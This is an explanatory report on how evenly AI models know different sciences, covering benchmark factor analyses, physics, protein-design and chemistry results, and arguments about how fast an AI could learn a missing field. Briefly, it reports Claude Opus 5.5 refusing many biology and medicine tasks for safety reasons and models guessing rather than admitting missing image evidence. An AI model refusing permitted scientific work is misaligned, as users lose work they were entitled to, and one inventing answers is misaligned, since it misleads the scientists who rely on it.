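Vintage models are small because little old text has been digitized. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a collection of Polish text from before 1918 and models trained on it, gives the amount of training data for two of the larger projects. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens of English, and Ranke-4B, a series of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, was trained on 80 billion. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train a model that was still weak by current standards.

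Much of the old text also contains errors, because software transcribed it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the uncorrected transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 per cent. The modern twin's training text didn't have this problem, so part of its lead over talkie comes from cleaner text rather than knowledge of the modern world.

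*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, shows how much these handicaps affect performance. On its knowledge questions, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, even though talkie was trained only on old text. Model size seems to explain a good part of this gap. Among the modern Qwen2.5 models, the score rose from 25.5 with 7 billion parameters to 50.2 with 72 billion. The basic version of talkie outscored the other models when the test measured only how probable each model rated the possible answers, so some of talkie's weakness may come from difficulty using its knowledge to write an answer.

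Success in a test like the one Hassabis proposed would therefore be much stronger evidence than failure. If a model with a 1911 cut-off produced general relativity, and a search of its training text found no leak, that would show that a reasoner can rebuild a major piece of missing physics. Failure would most likely mean that the model was not a good enough reasoner, since very few people with the same books could have done it either.

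## How general AI models perform in different sciences

Vintage and filtered models lack whole areas of science because researchers chose training text that omits them. The companies behind the strongest models train on nearly all the science they can collect, apart from some material they leave out for safety. Such a model could still be weak in one science, perhaps because little text about that science exists or because working in it depends on things that text conveys badly. If ability in one science reliably predicts ability in the others, such weaknesses should be rare.

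### How closely abilities go together

Psychologists find *g* in people's test scores by factor analysis, and the same method works on the scores of AI models. It treats a model's score on a test as the sum of two parts, one that depends on how able the model is in general and one that is particular to the test:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\,g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *z* is the score of model *i* on test *j*, in standard deviations from the average across models. The model's general level is *g*, the test's *loading* λ is how strongly scores on it depend on that level, and *e* is the remainder. Nobody observes *g* directly, so the analysis estimates the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between tests. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 that share nothing else should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its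 scores that *g* accounts for, which is 81 per cent for the first test and 64 per cent for the second.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. In people, the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

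The strongest correlations were between the knowledge tests, at 0.98 or 0.99. One test covered law, ethics and philosophy, another covered medicine and health, and a third covered a mixture that included marketing and computer security. In Rusche and Ziegler's sample of people, the typical correlation between knowledge of two subjects was 0.19. Some of this difference comes from measurement, since the models answered far more questions per subject. But people also apply their ability to a few subjects, as Cattell argued, while a language model is trained on text about everything, and a larger model usually learns more about every subject.

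Other analyses also find that abilities are correlated, but they differ in how many factors they find. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which roughly correspond to comprehension, reasoning and predicting text.

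Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component captures about half of the variation in the underlying scores. Models also rank in much the same order on benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category.

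Epoch AI calls the two explanations for such a pattern "deep" and "contingent". On the deep explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. On the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Both explanations predict nearly the same scores today, but only the contingent one predicts that a model would fall behind in chemistry if its developer neglected the subject.

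The second-largest component in the same data is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic's Claude models had the highest values on this component. They did well at tasks that require a series of actions on a computer, which Anthropic had worked on, and less well at vision and advanced mathematics.

Much of the correlation also comes from including old models. A model from 2019 is bad at everything and one from 2025 is good at most things, so scores on any two tests will correlate if both models are included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports weaker correlations among recent models released within a few months of each other. On a set of four tests, the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models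 trained to reason at length had begun to differ from models with broad recall. Four models are far too few to confirm this, but the result is a reason not to assume that the strongest current models perform as evenly across tests as the historical correlations imply.

### Correlated scores and shared weaknesses

Even a perfect correlation between two sciences would not show that models are good at both. Suppose that four models take tests in three sciences, with these invented results:

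| Model | Physics | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 10% |
| B | 55% | 58% | 15% |
| C | 70% | 75% | 20% |
| D | 85% | 86% | 25% |

The correlation between the physics and chemistry scores is exactly 1, because each step up of 15 points in physics goes with a step up of 5 in chemistry. Yet the best model fails three-quarters of the chemistry test. The formula for a correlation shows why:

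$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation formula first subtracts the averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ from every score. A weakness that all the models share lowers the average and therefore doesn't affect the result. Factor analysis starts from correlations, so it can't detect such a weakness either. If every developer lacked the same kind of chemical data, the general factor would look just as strong.

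*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports the scores of six models in biology, physics and chemistry. On one set of questions, models that scored higher in one subject tended to score higher in the others (the correlations between subjects were 0.93 to 0.97), but five of the six did worst in chemistry. The average score was 0.64 in biology, 0.62 in physics and 0.50 in chemistry. On another set, all six did worst in chemistry. The paper attributes low scores on its open-ended chemistry and physics questions to specialised concepts that overlap little with general training text. The chemistry questions may also have been harder, although the strongest model scored about the same in all three sciences on the first set (0.82 in biology and chemistry, and 0.84 in physics).

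Individual models can have unusual profiles too. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), models judge research papers from several disciplines, and most score highest in physics, where five scored between 46.9 and 70.7. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 15.8 in physics but 58.6 in finance and 49.8 in medicine, which the paper attributes to its mix of training data. This may show a gap in one science, but a single low score is not enough to establish ignorance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 6.3 in physics, which the paper attributes to a faulty run.

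### A profile of GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists a model's abilities separately, whereas an index reduces the model to one number. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities it lists come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, and each is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
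|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 knew a great deal but could store nothing new for the long term, much like Drexler's expert with amnesia. The table describes models as of October 2025, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family. Vision, at least, remains a weakness and accounts for many of the errors newer models make.

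The scoring gives very little weight to particular sciences. All the natural sciences together are worth 2 of the 100 points, and GPT-4 already had both. If physics, chemistry and biology count about equally, an AI that knew no physics could still score more than 99. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised knowledge because they want to measure what most educated people can do. Readers can therefore learn a lot about a model's general ability from its score, but almost nothing about whether it could work as a physicist.

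### Theoretical physics

For specialised physics, the best current evidence is a set of 50 unpublished research problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). World experts supplied the problems, which cover 11 areas, including fluid flow, particle physics and gravitation. An expert in the right speciality could typically solve one in about a day or less, but hardly any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

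OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of about $2.30 each. When the experts checked several other answers that had seemed wrong, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. None of the models solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two Chinese models with freely available weights solved 27 and 21.

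Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, which a person would have to look up. Yet the five models solved 174 problems between them without web search and only 177 with it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the research literature. These systems have therefore learned a lot of physics, in addition to any general reasoning ability they have.

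The weaker models sometimes had the right formula but misused it. One problem concerns a black hole in four dimensions, and the closest published calculation is for five dimensions. Gemini and GLM-5.3, one of the Chinese models, found the paper and applied its formulas without adapting them to four. Chi's undergraduate did something similar when he set the two forces equal in the spring problem.

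All 50 problems have a definite answer and can be solved with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist does this kind of calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory and finding a question worth asking about it. They did not test those earlier steps.

### Biology and protein design

Biology has fewer problems that a model can solve by calculation alone, so some of the best tests take place in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. The main experiment had four steps, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

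1. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the place marked where a new, small protein should attach.
2. It wrote code that generated shapes for the small proteins.
3. A specialised model proposed the chain of amino acids for each shape, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.
4. A partner laboratory made 322 of them and tested whether they attached.

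Thirty-five of the 322, or 10.9 per cent, attached to their targets, eighteen of them to one target and only one to another. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, but as Infobae notes, such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as attachment.

The specialised models chose the amino acids and helped with the selection, so this experiment tests GPT-6.2 only on the shapes. In other experiments the model wrote the amino acid sequences itself. It redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) still attached. This rate is much higher than 10.9 per cent partly because the original antibodies already attached to their targets.

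The same family of models is poor at the closely related task of predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does. *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that an internal OpenAI model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised model ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. A description such as "good at biology" is therefore too broad, because a model can be strong at one task and weak at another within a single branch of biology.

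Some scientists suspect that the models are partly reproducing proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. That explanation fits less well with a test by the researcher Xinming Tu, reported in the same article, in which the latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised models trained on large collections of sequences.

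### Chemistry and laboratory evidence

Chemistry has the clearest comparisons with human experts, and the results are mixed. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,180 questions taken from published papers. Each shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, describes something chemists observed, and asks which of four features of the drawing explains it. Eight chemists answered 600 of the questions and averaged 73.3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 76.7 per cent on the same 600.

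The chemists came from different branches of chemistry, and one of them scored 94.1 per cent on questions from his own branch. So GPT-5.4 was slightly better than the average chemist across chemistry as a whole, but probably worse than a specialist working in their own branch. Scientists who move to a new field lose much of that advantage, as the pivot penalty shows, whereas the model does not specialise in one field.

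Models did worse than human experts on *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 203 difficult questions, mostly in organic chemistry. The experts scored 36.3 per cent, and the best of the ten models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8 per cent. Chemistry students at leading universities qualified as experts. All ten models are at least a generation behind the current ones.

Much of the difficulty came from SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). In a separate set of simple questions, reasoning models predicted the properties of compounds correctly about 90 per cent of the time. But the ten models converted a compound's common name into SMILES correctly only 29 to 57 per cent of the time. Human chemists use software for this and hardly ever get it wrong. A model might work out the product of a reaction and still lose the mark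 because it can't write that product in SMILES.

Newer models still struggle with evidence from real laboratories. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about spectra, microscope images and other results from chemistry, biology and materials science. Gemini 4 Argon did best with 54.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all the physics problems, scored 53.7 per cent. The average scores were similar across the three sciences, at 35.6 per cent in chemistry, 34.7 in biology and 31.8 in materials science. The models seem to have trouble with experimental evidence in general rather than with one science.

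Four models that their developers had specialised for science averaged 25.0 per cent, against 37.3 per cent for the 24 general-purpose models. The specialised models may have been smaller or older, which Han and colleagues did not control for. Still, the result does not support the idea that field knowledge can replace general ability in this kind of work.

### Why percentages from different fields are not comparable

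The results so far range from 98 per cent in physics to 11 per cent in protein design, which might suggest that AI is nine times better at physics than at biology.

| Source | Task | Best AI result | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Reach the right final answer to a physics problem | 98% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Choose the right explanation out of four | 77% | 73% |
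| Han and colleagues | Answer a question about laboratory results | 55% | – |
| Hu and colleagues | Work through difficult problems in chemistry | 28% | 36% |
| OpenAI | Design a protein that attaches to a target | 11% | – |

The percentages depend on what counts as success. Guessing scores 25 per cent on questions with four options and almost nothing when the answer is a long number. A random protein would almost never attach to a chosen target, so a success rate of 11 per cent is an achievement, and it is enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs and needs only a few to work.

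They depend even more on how hard the questions are. For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score. In its simplest form, with *C* for the model's capability and *D* for the test's difficulty, such a curve is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C - D)}}$$

Suppose a model is equally capable in two sciences, with *C* = 5 in both, but the physics test has a difficulty of 3 and the chemistry test a difficulty of 6. The model will score about 88 per cent in physics and 27 per cent in chemistry, only because the chemistry test is harder.

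Authors also choose their questions in different ways. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI could already solve, to get a fair sample of research calculations. Hu and colleagues wrote questions intended to challenge experts. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.8 per cent on those questions, while its immediate successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.0 per cent in ChemExplain. These scores differ by 50 points even though the models are closely related and both tests cover the same science, so a similar gap between two sciences need not mean that models are better at one of them.

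Comparing each score with human experts' scores on the same questions is better, but the result depends on who the experts are. A model that outscores eight chemists from mixed specialities may score lower than a chemist working in his own speciality. Using one set of tasks and one scoring method for every field also helps, and *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) does this for 100 tasks. With its reasoning time set to medium, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.45 in chemistry, 0.40 in materials science, 0.38 in biology and 0.52 in medicine. At the maximum setting, it scored 0.41 in medicine. There were only 12 medical tasks, and if the setting alone can change a score by 0.11, the differences between fields are too small to rely on.

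In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher overall average than Astra (0.49 against 0.43), but the two averages cover different sets of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many tasks for safety reasons that it has scores for only 4 of the 20 in biology and none in medicine. Han and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which lowers the Claude models' results in biochemistry and can make a model look incompetent in a science it knows well.

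### Missing facts and guessing

A lack of field knowledge explains only some of the remaining failures. A chemist on Chen's team sorted GPT-5.4's 140 wrong answers to the experts' questions by cause, attributing 30 to missing chemical knowledge, 10 to misreading the drawing and 100 to choosing the wrong feature as the main explanation. ChemVLM, a much smaller model built for chemistry, made 150 errors from missing knowledge on the same questions. Missing knowledge seems to account for a smaller share of errors as models improve.

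A model that lacks a fact can either guess or admit the gap. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this by penalising wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. Han and colleagues tested something similar by removing the images from their questions. The 28 models pointed out the missing evidence, instead of answering, in only 9 per cent of cases. The instructions asked for an answer, which may have encouraged guessing, but some models admitted the problem much more often than others. Two models with the same gap in chemistry could therefore differ in how useful they are to a chemist, who can look up a fact that a model admits it lacks but may not notice one that it makes up.

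### Visual perception

Laboratory sciences rely on images more than theoretical physics does, so a model's difficulty in reading images can be mistaken for weak knowledge of biology. In Han and colleagues' study, the most common cause of error was imprecise reading of an image, such as taking the wrong value from a spectrum or a curve, which accounted for about a third of the typical model's errors. About a fifth occurred because the model gave the usual result and ignored what the image showed.

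An experiment by Haznitrama and colleagues separates visual perception from reasoning unusually well. Models had to find tokens hidden in a grid of boxes without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when given only pictures of the grid and 0.99 when also given a written description. The description added no information, so the model could evidently plan the search but had trouble interpreting the pictures.

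Many of the models that Han and colleagues tested are newer than GPT-5, so the weakness has not gone away. They argue that better reasoning alone will not remove it. A model that knows which part of a curve matters and reasons correctly from it will still reach the wrong conclusion if it misreads the value.

GPT-5.4 misread very few of the molecules in ChemExplain, however. Recognising a ring or a group of atoms in a clean drawing is apparently much easier for models than measuring the height of a peak. Letting models measure images with software helps somewhat, but in Han's study, tools raised the best score only from 54.9 to 56.1 per cent.

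### Research judgement

In 100 of its errors, GPT-5.4 picked the wrong explanation even though it had seen the right features and knew the relevant chemistry. When it was reminded of both, it still got most of these questions wrong. A chemist who tried the 100 questions without the source papers got 60 right, and most of those he missed were outside his own area. This suggests that judging which of several plausible causes matters most is part of knowing a field rather than a general reasoning skill. Physicists used similar judgement when they suspected OPERA's equipment.

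In physics, Chandra and colleagues describe a similar weakness from their own experience. Models asked to suggest new problems focus on details that physicists find dull, and they are slow to switch to a simpler question when the original proves too hard. The researchers say they can't quantify this and others may have found differently.

Judging finished papers is only part of this skill, but it is easier to measure than the rest. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, the judgements of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max correlated with the benchmark's reference values at 0.78 in physics but only 0.31 in medicine. The paper attributes the good physics result partly to how much the model had learned about the subject, which fits the idea that judgement depends on knowing a field.

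### Bench skill

Choosing what to do at the bench depends partly on knowledge, and models are also weak at that. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) uses a company's unpublished experiments to test whether models can predict reaction outcomes and choose catalysts. Leading models answered basic questions about small molecules reasonably well, but did poorly on the decisions a chemist has to make before starting work. Unpublished results are a fair test of what a model can do without having read the answer. They are also a likely reason for the poor scores, since much of what chemists know about failed reactions is never published.

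Carrying out the work also requires tacit knowledge, which a model that can only write has to convey in words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested this with people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted a series of standard biology tasks, some with the help of AI models and others with only the internet. The group with AI was no more likely to complete the core series. It did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could be due to chance.

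Those models are now well over a year old, and better ones might help more, especially if they could watch a novice work and point out mistakes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that this newer OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of its four tests of biological knowledge. Higher scores on such tests do not necessarily bring equal gains in lab work. The builders of the TEA laser had good written reports, but most still had to visit a working laser.

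## How a general reasoner could close a gap in its knowledge

The language student who drew a curved path for the ball could take a course in mechanics and draw a straight one next year. If an AI could learn a missing science in an afternoon, its ignorance would hardly matter. People who expect such gaps to be brief seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. General ability includes the ability to learn.
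2. A general reasoner can get hold of the knowledge it lacks.
3. It can learn that knowledge quickly.
4. It can then use the knowledge to do the work of the field.
5. So a gap in its knowledge of a science will close soon after it sets out to close it.

If general ability means the ability to learn, the first premise is true by definition. Current AI systems satisfy it only in part, because a released language model normally retains nothing between conversations unless someone saves notes for it or trains it further. The other premises are empirical and may be true of some sciences but not others. The argument also assumes that nobody prevents the system from learning. A developer who removed dangerous biology from a model's training data, for example, is unlikely to give the model access to that material later.

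### Reading, deriving and experimenting

The student could find out what the ball does by looking it up, working it out from Newton's first law if she knew that law, or rolling a ball through a tube and watching, and an AI has the same three options.

| Route | What it can supply | What it requires | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Anything that someone has recorded | Access to the record | How fast the system reads and learns |
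| Deriving | Consequences of known principles | The principles, and calculations short enough to finish | How fast the system thinks |
| Experiment | Facts that nobody has recorded | Equipment and the skill to use it | How fast the thing under study changes |

A model that has never read any chemistry can find most of what it lacks in a library. Much of the debate about how fast an AI could learn is about undiscovered science, which can't be looked up, so the debate's conclusions only partly apply to a model that is learning what chemists already know.

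In the comments on Bensinger's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person argued that an AI might propose thousands of high-temperature superconductors but would have to make and test them to find one that worked, which would slow it down. The reply was that an AI could also search published papers for conclusions that people had missed, although a lack of experiments might delay it by some months. The commenter agreed and gave protein folding as an example, since the data had been available before AlphaFold but nobody could use them to predict structures accurately. Someone else objected that predictions still need testing, and that existing data are unlikely to settle a question such as what dark matter is.

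AlphaFold found regularities that biologists had overlooked in their own records, but those records held the results of decades of laboratory work. It therefore supports both the case for reasoning from existing data and the objection that reasoning can't replace experiments. The objection is much weaker for a model that merely lacks knowledge of chemistry, because chemists have already done the experiments and published many of the results.

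### How much a strong reasoner needs to see

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks people badly underestimate what a strong reasoner could derive from a little data. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Over about a month and a half, these changes encode a picture of 4,194,304 bits. Another picture arrives every ten years. After the second, physicists are fairly sure that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

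Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his evidence. He claims that a perfect reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that there are theoretical limits. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. One new bit also can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. At best, then, 20 bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. By comparison, an uncompressed phone photo contains hundreds of millions of bits.

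A computational physicist who blogs as titotal answered in 2023 that most of those bits are useless. Once a reasoner has seen 20 frames of an apple falling at a constant acceleration, the twenty-first tells it almost nothing. Two apples that fall side by side even look like evidence against Newton's theory, because they both move towards the ground and not towards each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the gravitational force between them is

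$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times 0.1\times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

This force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently because the post doesn't divide by the apple's mass, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. An experiment like that has to be planned, and no amount of thought about the video can replace it.

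Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would consider general relativity, and a mathematician could write down its equations without seeing anything fall. But she could also write down countless other theories, and she couldn't choose between them from three frames of video, so she couldn't calculate an orbit with any confidence. Competence requires good reason to pick the right theory, and on that point titotal has the stronger argument. As titotal acknowledges, the example is much harder than anything a real AI would face, because a real AI can read physics books.

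Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Speed* (2008) gives a more realistic case. Einstein believed that nobody in a closed room could tell how fast the room was moving, and wanted something similar to hold for acceleration. He also knew that the mass that makes an object hard to push always equals the mass that gravity acts on. From these ideas and the requirement that a new law fit the existing ones, he arrived at general relativity with hardly any new data. In Yudkowsky's view, Einstein had learned from the known laws what physical laws are generally like, and this left few candidates for the next one.

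In a comment on the essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein spent 1913 to 1915 on a wrong version of general relativity. One reason Einstein gave it up was that it predicted only about half of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. So even the best-known case of armchair physics needed an astronomical measurement to correct its error.

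Einstein was also extremely well informed. His method could help a mind that knows all of physics except gravity, but not one that knows no physics, because that mind would have no laws from which to guess the next. The method should also work less well in cell biology, where few general laws connect the facts.

### Hanson's case for content

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in 2011 about whether the first advanced AI could quickly overtake the rest of the world. *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) describes the scenario Hanson rejects, in which a research team discovers something powerful about how to think and builds an AI that uses it to find further improvements. The AI becomes so good at learning that after a few weeks it knows more than everyone else put together, despite starting with almost no knowledge.

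Hanson doubts that such powerful discoveries about thinking remain to be made. He interprets the research on innovation as showing that most value comes from many small improvements, and he sees no reason why intelligence should be an exception. He expects the abilities of future AI to come mainly from vast knowledge and computing power. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks intelligence depends on having many tools that are not fully general.

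He also cites Douglas Lenat's experience with Eurisko, a program Lenat wrote before Cyc. Lenat concluded that the main obstacle was how little knowledge the program had, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. If that is right, a mind that knows nothing learns slowly at first, however good its general methods are.

But the same idea suggests that an AI with a gap in only one science would catch up quickly. Suppose that a learner's speed is proportional to the relevant knowledge it already has. If *k* is that knowledge, *c* is a constant, and the learner has to get from *k*₀ to *K*, then

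$$\frac{dk}{dt} = ck, \qquad t = \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{K}{k_0}$$

A learner that starts with 1 per cent of what it needs takes 4.6/*c*, nearly seven times as long as one that starts with half, which takes 0.69/*c*. A model trained on everything except chemistry is more like the one that starts with half, because mathematics, physics and experience of reading scientific papers are all useful in chemistry. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that begins with almost no knowledge than against one with a single gap.

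Later AI systems partly support Hanson. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions, one commenter sided with Hanson on the value of human knowledge because the most useful systems of the time, apart from game-playing programs, relied heavily on imitating human experts. However, language models acquired that knowledge from a great deal of text using a fairly simple general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Lenat's plan to enter it by hand.

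### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks what would slow down an AI that was already smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He imagines millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He suggests studying how much a task gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same, as economists study how much a farm gains from one more worker when the amount of land stays the same.

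He lists five things that could hold such an AI back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much unless it built a bigger accelerator sooner. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that better measurements extend a forecast only slightly. If an error doubles every day, measuring a million times more precisely adds only about 20 days.

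The speed of the outside world matters most for experiments that depend on one another. Suppose a project takes *n* rounds of experiment. In each round the scientist waits *w* days for the result and thinks for *h* days about what to try next. An AI that thinks *s* times as fast finishes in

$$T = n\left(w + \frac{h}{s}\right)$$

Suppose the work takes 20 rounds of experiments, each with two days of waiting and three days of thinking. A person needs 100 days. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast needs about 41, and even infinite speed would leave 40 days of waiting. To finish much sooner, the AI has to choose its experiments well enough to need fewer rounds. If ten are enough, it finishes in about 20 days.

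Amodei pictures an AI that does everything a biologist does, including directing experiments and inventing new methods, rather than one that only analyses other people's data. He estimates that major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, happen about once a year and together drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks they could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

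One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that comes from the immune systems of bacteria. He says that people had known of the natural system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. Biologists did notice the odd DNA sequences in the 1980s, but they didn't know what the sequences were for, and it took experiments in the 2000s to confirm that they were part of an immune system. His account therefore overstates how much of the delay was due to a lack of insight. Cleverer biologists might have guessed the function sooner, but they would still have had to test the guess.

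A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident most of these obstacles are unavoidable, since AI could devote much more thought to them than people ever have. Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI to find ways around many of them in time, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells, but he still sees diminishing returns to intelligence. In an interview with Ross Douthat, quoted in *Dario probably doesn’t believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better at some tasks than 100 million geniuses.

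These obstacles affect a model filling a gap in its knowledge less than they affect science as a whole. The model can read the result of a ten-year clinical trial instead of repeating it. It faces the same delays as everyone else only when it needs something that nobody has written down.

### Learning from documents in the prompt

The quickest way to teach a released model something is to put it in the prompt. In 2025, O'Brien's filtered biology models could answer questions on the subject they had missed when the prompt included the relevant passage, and in 2026 the lists of facts in KRUX raised the scores of small models. But in both experiments, the model only had to apply a few sentences that someone else had chosen.

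Learning a whole system of rules is harder. In tests by Levine and his colleagues, talkie could write only the simplest Python programs from the examples in its prompt. Talkie is a weak model, so its results are weak evidence about the best current models. They do show that the right examples are not enough if a model can't generalise from them.

Even a much stronger model can misuse the right document after reading it. In the 2026 test of theoretical physics, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 found the closest published calculation for the black hole problem but misapplied its formulas, while GPT-6 Astra solved the problem. All three could access the formulas, so they probably differed in how well they understood the formulas' assumptions. The premise that a reasoner can use what it learns therefore becomes more plausible as general ability improves, but access to documents isn't enough to make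 it true.

These results also leave open whether a leading model could learn an entire science this way, because Astra had already learned a great deal of physics before it saw the problem. A fair test would give an equally capable model a large body of material that was not in its training, then ask it to solve problems that require combining many parts of that material.

### Learning that lasts

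A prompt is a poor place to store knowledge of a science, because its length is limited and the model loses its contents when the conversation ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the human brain, in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. A neural network's knowledge is spread across all its connections, so training it on something new can damage what it learned before. Many researchers regard this as a serious obstacle to *continual learning*, the gradual addition of new knowledge to old.

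One way around the problem is to let a model write notes for later copies of itself. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that models already do something similar when a long task fills the prompt: they write a summary and continue from it. It predicts that such memories, together with longer prompts, will be a practical substitute for continual learning in 2026 and 2027. It also proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to write better notes. A natural reward would be how well a later copy performs with the notes.

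Notes work well for knowledge that fits into sentences, such as "this reaction fails if the flask is damp", but less well for judgement. A chemist who has seen a thousand reactions has a feel for which ones will work. Someone else won't get that feel from reading a list of the thousand results unless they can generalise from it as they read.

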